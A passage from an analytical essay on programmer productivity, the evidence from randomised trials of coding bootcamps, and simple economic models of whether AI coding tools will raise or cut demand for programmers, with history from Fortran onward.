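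The largest of Jørgensen's four data sets came from a course that taught developers to plan and measure their own work. Bill Nichols, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had analysed it earlier in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), using the 494 participants who had written all ten of the course's exercises in C. In the Changelog interview *The 10x developer myth*, he described the exercises as an afternoon's work for a reasonably experienced programmer. The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest was as high as 55:1 on single exercises. Over all ten it was about 17:1, not far from the 21:1 in the table, and half the participants were within a factor of two of one another.

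Nichols also found that the same people were seldom the best or the worst on every exercise. He ranked everyone from 1 to 494 on each exercise, and a typical participant's ranks spread over about 249 places. All but 12 of the 494 beat the average time at least once. He estimated that about half of the variation in times came from differences between people, and the other half from the same person doing better on one exercise than on another. Jørgensen used a different statistical model on the same data and estimated that variation within the same person made up 37 per cent.

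Even with the larger estimate, half of the variation remains, so calling individual differences a myth goes too far. Jørgensen's model implies that a developer at the upper quartile of lasting ability works nearly twice as fast as one at the lower quartile, which matters a great deal to an employer who pays both the same salary. But with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one programmer in 500,000 would be ten times as fast as the median, and that figure depends on the extremes of the distribution, which a data set of this size is too small to check.

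Short exercises may hide some of what makes a programmer exceptional. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, only 15 of 100 professionals produced an acceptable solution to the hardest task, and a ratio of speeds can't describe how they differ from the other 85. He also cites a record of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application over twelve years, in which one programmer completed 8.3 per cent of all the tasks. That is about 16 times an equal share, but some of the gap reflects hours worked, since not everyone worked on the application full time. The training company Construx, which defends the ten-times claim in *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, suggests that about a tenth of people in software may set their projects back. If so, a best-to-worst ratio is meaningless, because the worst programmers' output is negative.

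None of these figures separates aptitude from practice. The participants in Nichols's course differed in education and experience, and some were managers who had not programmed for a while. A lasting difference between two people could come from any of these factors, as well as from ability they had before learning to program.

### What do experts know that beginners don't?

An experienced programmer would probably take in these three lines of Python at a glance:

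```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

Given a loop that adds up a list of prices, a beginner has to work out what it does line by line, but anyone who has seen hundreds of such loops recognises it as a single pattern, much as a fluent reader recognises a word without spelling it out.

Experiments on memory support this account. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, summarises a 1981 experiment in which McKeithen and colleagues gave people two minutes to study a 31-line program and three minutes to write down what they remembered. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as people who had never programmed. When the researchers scrambled the order of the lines, most of the experts' advantage disappeared. A better general memory would have helped with both versions, so the advantage must have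 come mainly from knowing how programs usually fit together. The experiment included only six experts and four beginners, but Adelson reported the same year that experts recalled more code than novices, and in larger chunks.

In eye-tracking and rating experiments by Crosby and colleagues, experienced programmers concentrated on the most informative parts of a program, while beginners hardly distinguished between the parts. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses* found that programmers' brain responses to errors in the form and meaning of code also depend on their expertise.

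People have to learn to recognize patterns such as loops through study or practice, but aptitude may still play a part because some people may learn them faster. Experts are also the people who kept programming, and they may have done so because they found it easy.

### Does practice explain who becomes good?

In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that differences in expert performance come largely from deliberate practice, meaning structured activities intended specifically to improve performance. A programmer might do this by solving increasingly hard problems and going through each solution with a teacher, whereas ten years of ordinary work would not count.

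*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled research on deliberate practice. The amount of practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. Overall, it explained about 12 per cent, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

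Poor measurement explains some of the shortfall. People don't remember accurately how much they practised years ago, and performance at work is hard to score. Both errors weaken the measured link between practice and performance. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, acknowledges this problem in the pooled research, which covered more than 11,000 people, but says that practice still left most of the variation unexplained under a wide range of assumptions about the errors. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, ask whether Ericsson's view is a testable theory. A narrow definition of deliberate practice may give a stronger link with performance, but if researchers can tighten the definition whenever the link looks weak, no result could count against the theory.

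These percentages measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much of each person's skill comes from practice. If every violinist in an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played without it. The figure for professions therefore doesn't mean that practice contributes less than 1 per cent of a professional's skill. The differences that practice leaves unexplained reflect teaching, motivation, luck and measurement error as well as talent. The professions figure also combines different occupations, so it isn't an estimate for programmers.

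### Are more experienced programmers better?

Employers can't easily observe deliberate practice, so they ask for years of experience. Dieste and colleagues tested how well experience predicts performance among 115 programmers at four companies and three universities. They gave each programmer small problems and scored how well the code worked and how much of the job the programmer finished. Years of programming in industry made no detectable difference to either score. Programming experience from university and familiarity with the testing and editing tools used in the experiment tended to help.

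A larger study, *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020), found something similar in records from 1,356 developers who had taken the same kind of course as the 494 C programmers. Overall, developers with at least three years' experience wrote code no faster and made no fewer mistakes than those with less. The more experienced developers did work faster in Java and C++, but the researchers could not explain why the less experienced ones made fewer mistakes in C# and Visual Basic.

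Jørgensen even found a slightly negative correlation between years of experience and productivity. It was −0.27 among the C programmers and −0.22 in a separate group of 20 Norwegian professionals, though that group was too small for the result to be statistically significant. Jørgensen's C programmers, Nichols's and many of those in Shrikanth and colleagues' data are the same people, so these studies should count as roughly one piece of evidence, with Dieste and colleagues' experiments as another.

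Experience could improve programmers even if such comparisons don't show it. In the Changelog interview, Nichols suggested that companies promote their best programmers into management, which would leave weaker ones among the veterans. He also pointed out that university training had spread during those years, so newcomers may have started better prepared than their seniors.

The tasks matter at least as much. Participants received a complete specification and a few hours to write a small program from scratch. A senior engineer at the clinic from the first section might be no faster than a junior at writing the reminder function, but she might know that the phone company's system fails every Sunday night, or that patients complain if a message arrives before eight. These studies didn't test that kind of knowledge. They show that years on a CV are a poor guide to how fast and accurately somebody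 writes code, but experience may still be valuable to an employer in other ways.

Another explanation, from Dieste and colleagues, is that routine work is not deliberate practice. A developer who spends ten years making similar changes to the same system may stop improving after the second year. This is plausible, and it would explain why university experience helped when industry experience didn't. But it gets little support from the result for professions, where deliberate practice accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance.

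Experience matters much more near the beginning. Dieste and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which Soloway and colleagues asked students to solve a short problem that required a loop. Of those near the end of a first programming course, 19 per cent solved it, compared with 49 per cent of those in a second course and 83 per cent of advanced students. Weaker students had probably dropped out by the later stages, so teaching and practice can't explain the whole rise. But the rise is steep, and a 2014 study mentioned by Shrikanth and colleagues also related performance to the first few years of experience. Skill in writing code may well grow quickly at first and then level off.

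### How long does it take?

The usual estimates of how long it takes to become an expert are rules of thumb. Research on expertise in other fields suggested about ten years or 10,000 hours, though Dieste and colleagues stress that the number varies with the field and the kind of instruction. By a 1993 rule specific to software, a novice becomes an expert after 5,000 hours. Shrikanth and colleagues treated this as three years of work and found no overall difference between developers with less experience than that and developers with more.

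Hours of practice are also hard to convert into years of work. If 5,000 hours is three years' work and developers spend 29 per cent of their time writing code, as in the field study cited earlier, then 10,000 hours of writing code would take about 20 years. Counting design, testing and debugging as practice would shorten that considerably. Most people probably need several years to become expert, with no particular threshold at 5,000 or 10,000 hours.

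Becoming employable takes less time, but how much less depends on both what employers want and how fast people learn. As a rough range, a coding bootcamp takes three to six months, or about 500 to 1,000 hours at 40 hours a week, and a university degree takes three or four years. These course lengths do not show that a student is ready for a job at the end, or that everyone needs the same amount of time.

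Differences in learning speed could matter a lot. If the average person needed 1,000 hours to reach the standard for a first job, and people kept learning at the pace they showed in Prat and colleagues' experiment, the fastest of the 36 learners would need about 625 hours and the slowest about 1,540. Nobody has tested whether people keep the same pace for that long. At 40 hours a week, the fastest would take under four months and the slowest about nine. The slowest learner would therefore not reach the standard in a six-month bootcamp, but would with another three months of study.

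## Does training large numbers of people make them employable as programmers?

A student who learns quickly enough for a six-month course still has to finish it, get a technology job and keep that job. A training scheme can get students through one of these steps but not the next.

In the 2010s a loose "learn to code" movement of charities, companies and politicians argued that short courses could make large numbers of people employable as programmers. Its main argument was that employers could not find enough programmers. *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by the advocacy group Code.org of 381,904 open computing jobs in the United States in 2023, when only 90,942 computer science graduates entered the workforce. Bootcamps seemed a good way to fill the gap because they are shorter and cheaper than a degree. The World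 Economic Forum's *Bootcamp* (2017) welcomed them in Latin America, where one in five young people neither worked nor studied. Governments helped pay for them through initiatives such as TechHire in the United States from 2015 and Skills Bootcamps in England from 2020.

Sceptics reply that many vacancies require experience, so the number of open jobs is a poor guide to beginners' prospects. They also suspect that anyone determined enough to finish a demanding course would have found a decent job without it. IT companies in Nairobi told World Bank researchers that they wanted theoretical knowledge and internship experience, and thought a university degree was better evidence of these than a bootcamp.

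### What a placement rate leaves out

Bootcamps usually answer the sceptics with a placement rate, the share of graduates who find work. Suppose a school admits 20 people, 15 finish, and 12 of those find work, while the five who dropped out do not. The school chose its 20 students by lot from 40 suitable applicants, and 10 of the 20 it turned away also find work. The same result then gives several different figures:

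| What the school could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with jobs, leaving out two who stopped looking | 12 ÷ 13 | 92% |
| Graduates with jobs | 12 ÷ 15 | 80% |
| Admitted students with jobs | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Effect of admission on having a job | 60% − 50% | 10 percentage points |

Only the last figure measures what the school achieved, and a school can't calculate it without a comparison group. The type of job also matters. If eight of the 12 jobs were in programming, and only two of the people turned away became programmers, admission raised the chance of a programming job by 30 percentage points, so an advertised rate can hide a good result as well as a poor one.

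Official figures have the same weakness. The headline statistics for England's Skills Bootcamps, which teach subjects from software to lorry driving, have no comparison group, and they count a new role or new responsibilities with the same employer as a successful outcome. Industry surveys also lack a comparison group. In one survey of more than 3,000 US bootcamp graduates, cited by Jabbari and colleagues, 79 per cent were employed after the course, but most people with similar backgrounds have jobs anyway. The average student was 31 and had seven years' work experience, and 74 per cent already had a bachelor's degree.

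Some advertised job placement rates were false. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against BloomTech, an online coding school formerly called Lambda School, where many students paid their fees out of their later salaries. The school had advertised that 71 to 86 per cent of students found jobs within six months of graduating. The regulator found that the school had reported rates to investors that were closer to 50 per cent, and as low as 30 per cent for some groups. The chief executive had also announced a 100 per cent placement rate for a group of one student. The regulator permanently banned the company from consumer lending.

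### Medellín

In a 2015 survey, 47 per cent of companies in Medellín, Colombia, said they needed junior developers. The World Bank and the city then paid most or all of the cost of a 12-week coding bootcamp for residents aged 18 to 28, who didn't need to know any programming. *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of the bootcamp. Of 903 applicants, 417 met the criteria. The course began in May 2016 with 120 students, and 161 other applicants formed the comparison group. Of the students, 108 finished, and 99 attended enough classes to earn a certificate.

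Before the course, 17 per cent of participants had jobs; when surveyed at least six months after it ended, 73 per cent did. But employment in the comparison group rose by almost as much. The estimated effect of the course was half a percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −10 to +11 points. Many applicants were students when they applied, so some of the rise was probably due to people finishing their studies and starting work.

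The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The trial also had trouble keeping its groups comparable. About 140 people turned down a place, more than took one up, and the organisers replaced them with people from the comparison list. This left people who would have declined a place in the comparison group but not in the trained group. Those who accepted may have been keener or had fewer alternatives, so the bias could go either way. The researchers also failed to get follow-up data from 42 of the 281 participants, even after hiring a survey firm to reach them.

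The trial provides even less evidence about whether the students became programmers. In their summary, Mulas and colleagues write that bootcamps may improve access to high-quality technology jobs, but they found no statistically significant effect on these jobs. Their category was also very broad and included any job title with the word "director", "analyst" or "advisor". The estimates printed for these jobs are identical to those for starting a business, apparently because of a copying error.

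The course ran into difficulties. Thieves robbed several students at the training centres in the first weeks, and police had to escort classes to the metro. Instructor turnover was high, and the provider never taught the planned sessions on teamwork and other social skills. The trial therefore tested only one troubled course, but it does show that a placement rate of 73 per cent can mean little.

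### Buenos Aires and Bogotá

*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, 2020) describes a larger trial that had a registered design and fewer such problems. In Buenos Aires and Bogotá, 803 women qualified for a 170-hour course spread over about four months, and a computer randomly selected 402 of them to receive a place and a scholarship covering most of the fee. The course taught the basics of building web pages, with optional sessions on confidence and communication, help with job applications and access to a job bank.

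*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, 2021) found that offering women a place improved their coding skills and made them more likely to get a technology job. The researchers also tested programming skill directly, which few studies of training do. They planned an exam with coding questions like those a candidate might face in an interview for a first technology job. The study is better evidence that ordinary beginners can be taught than any university pass rate, because the women who were not offered a place had wanted to learn just as much.

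*Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025), a review of research on digital training, reports that 283 of the 402 women enrolled and 241 finished. Two to five months after the course, the women offered a place were 6.7 percentage points (28 per cent) more likely than the others to have a job that involved coding, but 7.2 percentage points less likely to have any job. The offer had no significant effect on earnings.

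IPA's *Leveraging Digital Tools for Women's Skills Development and Economic Empowerment* (2026) gives larger figures for the same trial: a rise of 9.2 points in technology jobs and a fall of 9.8 points in employment. The two sets of numbers probably answer different questions. An offer does nothing for a woman who never enrols, so researchers can estimate the effect on those who did enrol by dividing the effect of the offer by the share who took it up. If 73 per cent of the women in the follow-up had enrolled, then

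6.7 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 9.2 and 7.2 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 9.9,

which almost exactly reproduces the larger figures. A government deciding how many places to fund needs the smaller ones, since some people will always turn a place down.

IPA traces the fall in employment mainly to women who had been unhappy in their jobs when the trial began. They were not officially unemployed, because they had stopped looking for work, perhaps while they waited for something better. If so, the fall may have been temporary, but a follow-up of two to five months is too short to tell. About a third of the comparison group also enrolled in another coding bootcamp, so the trial partly compared one bootcamp with another and may have underestimated the effect of taking a course.

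Taken at face value, the result means that one additional woman got a coding job for about every 15 who received an offer (1 ÷ 0.067). That is a modest return for people who mostly already had a job and a university education, but the course was cheap, at roughly $800 to $1,200 in full fees.

### Does it help to involve employers?

Later evaluations of similar courses also found small or short-lived gains. In a randomised trial in Peru, the government offered about 400 hours of free online training, and 60 per cent of those offered a place completed it. Freund and colleagues report that the offer raised the chance of an entry-level technology job by 1.2 percentage points, or about one extra job for every 83 places offered. On average, the offer had no effect on formal employment or income, because some courses helped while others did harm. The harmful courses seem to have taught skills that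 few local employers wanted. The trial relied on government records of formal jobs, so it would have missed people who found freelance work.

In a non-randomised evaluation in Chile, fewer than half of the shortlisted applicants enrolled in the course, and only about half of those finished. Formal employment was 8 percentage points higher within six months of the start of the course, but after a year the gain had disappeared everywhere except in the region around Santiago. Few other studies have followed graduates for long enough to show whether such gains last.

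Programmes with a job or internship built in have done better. The Dutch programme Make IT Work combines six months of full-time classes in programming and software engineering with a paid internship. In a randomised trial, participants worked and earned less than the comparison group during training, when they had little time to look for jobs, but afterwards they earned about €500 a month more. In Haiti, every graduate of a four-month data analysis course got an internship, and about a year later they were 34 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people who hadn't taken part. Three quarters of those with jobs were still at the company where they had interned. That study was small and not randomised, and the course cost about $6,000 a person.

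Such comparisons between countries can't show that the internships caused the difference, because the students, the teaching and the local economies differed too. A trial in Nairobi comes closer. It offered some young people a ten-day course in digital skills, and others the same course with a guaranteed job referral. IPA reports that the second group earned about 40 per cent more than people who received neither. Training alone had weak or negative effects for the first two years. The jobs were in outsourced office work, however, so the results may not apply to programming, where employers have more reason to care what an applicant can do.

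The US evidence points the same way but has similar limits. Per Scholas, a training charity that began in New York, took part in two large randomised trials of programmes designed around particular industries and closely linked to employers. According to Jabbari and colleagues' summary, one trial of 1,014 people found gains in employment and earnings, and the other, of 2,564 people, found higher earnings after three years. But Per Scholas mainly trained computer technicians to install and repair equipment and help users, and the other providers trained people for other industries. The trials are therefore good evidence for short vocational training but only indirect evidence about programming.

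Jabbari and colleagues studied LaunchCode, a free US programme with 20 weeks of evening classes followed by a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks. It selects students partly by an entrance exam, and the researchers used the exam scores to estimate the effect of admission. They found no significant effect on employment in science and technology jobs but a large effect on income four years later. Their method assumes that the scores are related to later pay only through admission, which is doubtful because people who do well on a test of problem solving might earn more anyway. Students who completed the apprenticeship gained nearly twice as much income as those who completed only the course, but employers had chosen which students became apprentices.

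### When applicants already have the skills

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) used trials in Poland to evaluate two programmes for women who had technical skills but no technology job. One paired each woman with a senior woman in the industry for four months. The other cost about $15 a person and set six assignments that built up to a complete project, such as a working web application, that the women could show to employers.

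In the mentoring trial, each mentor picked two candidates, and the researchers chose one of them at random. In the project trial, the researchers selected participants by lottery from the eligible applicants. A year after the programmes, they looked up the women's jobs on LinkedIn.

| New job within a year | Mentoring | Comparison group | Projects | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology job | 61% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
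| Other job | 4% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Any new job | 65% | 57% | 57% | 50% |

The effects on technology jobs, 15 and 11 percentage points, are larger than in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. Gains in new jobs of any kind were about half as large as the gains in technology jobs in the mentoring trial and somewhat smaller in the other, and neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. As in Latin America, the programmes affected the kind of job women got more than whether they got one.

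"Technology jobs" here include almost any post at a technology company outside finance, law and human resources, and about half the women were designers, not programmers. Even so, the project programme produced one extra technology job for about every nine places, at a cost of roughly $140 per extra job. This suggests that some women had learned skills but were held back because they lacked evidence to show employers that they could do the work. Poland's technology sector was also growing fast, and a portfolio may be worth less where employers are not hiring.

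### Retraining in a declining region

People need new work most where their region's main industry is disappearing, but those regions may have few technology companies to hire them. The non-profit Mined Minds offered free coding courses in the coalfields of Pennsylvania and West Virginia, with the prospect of a job at the end. *They Were Promised Coding Jobs in Appalachia* (Robertson, 2019), a New York Times report, followed a class in Beckley, West Virginia. About ten people reached the final weeks. Only one formally graduated, and he was delivering takeaway food when the article appeared. More than two dozen former students were suing the organisation.

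The teaching, the organisation and the local job market may all have contributed to the result in Beckley, so this one class doesn't prove that former miners are unable to learn to program, or that nobody could run a good course there. In Chile, the gains lasted only around the capital, which fits the idea that location matters. In Poland, however, mentoring raised technology employment by 26 percentage points among women in small towns and by only 3 points among women in Warsaw. Athey and Palikot think this is because women outside the big cities had fewer contacts in the industry, which a mentor could supply. The difference is not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that a scheme can sometimes make up for distance from employers.

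### Would the results hold for everyone?

All these studies concern people who wanted to become programmers, or at least to work in technology, and were willing to apply. Most also had to meet some standard. Applicants in Buenos Aires and Bogotá, for example, needed a high-school diploma and had to complete a preparatory assignment and pass an exam, so they were not typical adults.

The mentoring trial shows how much selection can matter. Of the women in its comparison group, whom mentors had picked but did not mentor, 46 per cent had a technology job a year later. Of 628 other applicants outside the experiments, three quarters of whom had applied for mentoring but not been picked, 28 per cent did. This 18-point gap is larger than the effect of mentoring. A programme that chose its participants as well as the mentors did would therefore look successful even if it taught them nothing.

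Schools whose reputation or funding depends on placements have a reason to admit people who hardly need the course, because that is the easiest way to raise a placement rate. The World Bank calls this "cream skimming" and describes schemes that reward providers for training more disadvantaged people. Paying by results without such a reward could make the problem worse.

But people who don't apply are not necessarily less able. In field experiments in Peru and Mexico, the economist Maria Guadalupe and a colleague changed the message women received about a technology training programme. The new message presented successful women as role models and gave information about pay and a network of other women. Applications doubled, and the results suggested that some women with strong cognitive skills had not been applying because they felt technology was not for people like them. So a course's effect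 on current applicants could be larger or smaller than its effect on people who might be persuaded to apply.

The success rate would probably be lower for adults in general. Many don't want to program, and reluctant students are less likely to finish. Even among the shortlisted applicants in Chile, only about 22 in 100 completed the course. Nobody has run a trial that offered programming training to a random sample of all adults, the direct way to find out. The existing trials can't confirm that almost anyone could become a programmer, and most of the courses were too short to refute it.

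A large scheme can also train more programmers than employers will hire, a problem that a small trial can't detect. Suppose a city's companies will hire 50 junior programmers this year. Training 100 people might help 20 of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, but training 5,000 would still leave only 50 jobs. If some of the applicants who lost out were in the comparison group, the training would look more effective than it was. A larger pool of programmers might eventually attract employers to the city, but a trial of a few hundred people can't test that.

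### Bootcamps since 2023

According to industry figures cited by Freund and colleagues, about 66,000 people worldwide graduated from bootcamps in 2023, over 12 per cent more than the year before, and the average cost was $14,000 each. The industry took in over $800 million from training in 2024, and more than 600 bootcamps were still operating in 2025.

Bootcamp graduates were finding it much harder to get work. According to *From bootcamp to bust* (Tong, 2025), a Reuters report, 37 per cent of students in the 2023 part-time programme at Codesmith, a US bootcamp, found full-time technical jobs within six months of graduating, down from 83 per cent in the second half of 2021. These placement rates have all the faults described above, but the school's way of counting is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The education company 2U, which ran bootcamps for many universities, announced in December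 2024 that it would stop offering them.

The timing suggests that AI contributed, but technology companies were also cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and bootcamp graduates were competing with a growing number of people with computer science degrees. Whatever the cause, the change makes the trials a less reliable guide to a course that starts now. The researchers in Medellín collected their last data in 2017, those in Buenos Aires and Bogotá in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and those in Poland in June 2023, all before coding agents were in common use. Beginners should still be able to learn some programming in a few months, but the effects on employment may not hold because they depend on how many beginners employers want to hire.

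## Does cheaper programming mean fewer programmers?

If AI lets four engineers do the work of five, a company can employ only four, or it can keep all five and build more software. Which choice is more common across the economy depends on how much more software people buy when the price falls. The number of beginners employers want to hire depends partly on the result.

### A model with one kind of programmer

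Suppose AI cuts the labour in each unit of software by 30 per cent, and the price falls by 30 per cent as a result. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the amount bought for each one per cent fall in price. If e is the same at every price, customers will buy 0.7^(−e) times as much software as before. Each unit needs only 0.7 times as much labour, so employment changes by the factor

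0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e).

| Elasticity of demand | Change in software bought | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

Employment falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an extreme example in which ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker.

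Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) uses the same model to show that a 1 per cent rise in productivity changes employment by about e − 1 per cent. Faster progress therefore creates jobs faster when e is above 1.

The model assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If they kept half of it, the price would fall by only 15 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then fall by 11 per cent instead of rising by 20 per cent. The model also assumes that wages and quality stay the same, that the AI costs nothing to run, and that nothing else changes how much software people want.

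It also describes a whole market. A company that cuts its prices can win customers from its competitors, so it may hire more people even if the industry needs fewer. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) warn that, for this reason, results for individual firms may differ from the effect on the whole economy.

Much software has no price, because companies write it for their own use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most software engineers work for firms outside the software industry. The model still applies if price means the cost of a project and demand means the number of projects worth paying for. The clinic might turn down a reminder system at $10,000 but commission it at $7,000.

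### Juniors and seniors

An elasticity above 1 protects everyone's job only if AI saves everyone's time equally. Suppose a unit of software takes 60 hours of junior engineers' time at $50 an hour and 40 hours of senior engineers' time at $100 an hour, and AI halves the junior hours. Assume also that wages stay fixed, the price changes in proportion to the cost, and the elasticity is 1.5. The cost falls from $7,000 to $5,500, so sales grow by a factor of (5,500 ÷ 7,000)^(−1.5), or about 1.44.

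| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit | $7,000 | $5,500 | −21% |
| Units sold | 100 | 144 | +44% |
| Junior hours | 6,000 | 4,310 | −28% |
| Senior hours | 4,000 | 5,740 | +44% |
| All hours | 10,000 | 10,050 | +0.5% |

Total hours barely change, but juniors lose more than a quarter of their work. AI halves the junior hours in each unit but lowers the price by only 21 per cent, because junior pay was less than half the cost. The elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.9 for extra sales to make up for the lost junior hours.

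The result would reverse if AI saved senior time instead. Halving the senior hours needed for the same output would cut total senior work by 17 per cent and raise junior work by 66 per cent. The result also assumes fixed wages. Juniors short of work might accept lower pay, and firms would then hire some of them back.

Raymond and Dillon's study of firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, partly matches the example. Adoption cut the hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 per cent, with no detectable change in total technical headcount. But the hiring of experienced engineers stayed level, whereas in the example it grows. Headcount probably held steady mainly because a large firm hires few people in a year compared with the number it already employs.

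### Why demand can stop growing

The elasticity of demand for a product can change as its price falls. Bessen explains this by supposing that buyers have many possible uses for the product, each worth a different amount, and buy it for every use worth more than the price.

Suppose the possible software projects in an economy have values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. At a cost of $80,000 each, companies build only the most valuable 20 per cent. If the cost falls by a tenth, to $72,000, they build 28 per cent, which is 40 per cent more projects, so the elasticity is 4. At a cost of $20,000, they already build 80 per cent, and another fall of a tenth raises this to only 82 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.25. Employment would grow as the cost fell towards $50,000, where the elasticity is 1, and shrink as it fell further.

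Several manufacturing industries have followed this path. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had all the cloth they wanted. The number of US production workers making broadwoven cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports explain part of the later decline. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.5 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.8 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

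He calls these figures very rough. They also come from fitting a curve to industries that had already risen and fallen, which is much easier than predicting when an industry will peak. Still, the history shows that even after a century of growth alongside automation, jobs may not keep growing for another decade.

### Earlier attempts to automate programming

People have been trying to automate programming since the early 1950s, when almost all programmers wrote in machine code or something close to it. To add two numbers, they had to specify where each number was stored in memory and where to put the answer. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that "automatic programming" often meant little more than letting programmers use names instead of numerical codes, or fetching ready-made routines from a library. Most of these systems made the computer run five to ten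 times more slowly. Some promoters still claimed that their systems had an almost human ability to understand what users needed, which made other programmers more sceptical of automatic programming.

John Backus led the IBM team that developed Fortran, which let people write formulas such as C = A + B and had the computer translate them into efficient machine code. The team wanted to reduce the cost of programming. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up a quarter to half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging could account for three quarters of the budget. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) described the benefits of having IBM's 704 computer "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, but without their errors.

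Fortran did much of what its designers hoped. Backus (1958) reported that after a year and a half it was producing over half the instructions at about sixty sites with an IBM 704, and that it had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter. If labour per program fell by three quarters and prices followed, the model implies that programmer employment would halve if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5 and double if it were 1.5.

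People had similar hopes for later tools. A committee of computer makers and government users designed Cobol in 1959 for business records, with statements close to English so that managers could read them. In the early 1980s the consultant James Martin argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* that office staff could build many of their own systems with "fourth-generation" languages, which produced a report or a data-entry form from a short description.

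| Tool | What it automated | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Early "automatic programming" | Looking up codes and memory addresses | Wrote out every step |
| Fortran | Turning formulas and loops into machine code | Chose the method, wrote the formulas, found the mistakes |
| Cobol | The same for business records | Worked out the rules of the business |
| Fourth-generation languages | Standard reports, forms and database searches | Designed and wrote anything unusual |

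None of these tools stopped the number of programmers from growing. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number in the United States rose from almost none around 1950 to millions today. They write that Fortran, Cobol and SQL, a language for searching databases, all raised hopes that everyone would soon be able to program, but that "it never happened".

Backus wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and many of them did so in Fortran. Spreadsheets later let accountants do calculations that had once needed a programmer. Demand for professional programmers still didn't fall, and they went on to build larger and more complicated systems.

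The history also doesn't show that cheaper programming caused all the growth. Computers became far cheaper over the same decades, and every new computer needed programs. The number of programmers might have risen for that reason even if the elasticity of demand for software had been below 1. The total also hides a decline in the narrower category of computer programmers, which was already shrinking long before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor see this decline as an early sign of the change that AI is now speeding up, though some of those jobs may just have been reclassified.

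Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, expected such tools to have limited effects and explained why in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise it, some of the difficulty of software is accidental and comes from clumsy languages and tools, which can improve. The rest is essential and comes from having to specify exactly what a program should do. Brooks argued that technologies that removed only accidental difficulty, including the AI of his day, would not make programmers ten times as productive.

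If a tool removes a share s of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, productivity rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), so a tenfold gain requires removing 90 per cent of the work. Coding took up 29 per cent of the week in the field study cited earlier. If AI did all of that coding instantly, productivity would rise by a factor of only 1.4. Labour per unit of output would fall by 29 per cent, about the same as in the first example above, so even perfect automation of coding could raise or lower employment, depending on demand.

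### How elastic is the demand for software?

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much demand for software rises when its price falls (its price elasticity). Narayanan and Kapoor call software "highly 'price elastic'" but give no figure. They point out that the amount of software has grown a millionfold, that a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and that people now use AI to write small single-purpose programs that would not have been worth paying for before. These examples make it plausible that plenty of demand remains, but they don't show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

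Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, offers the most useful numbers. He estimates that output per US software developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Real software output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so employment rose as well. He counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. (This is well above the 1.7 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, probably because it comes from a household survey.)

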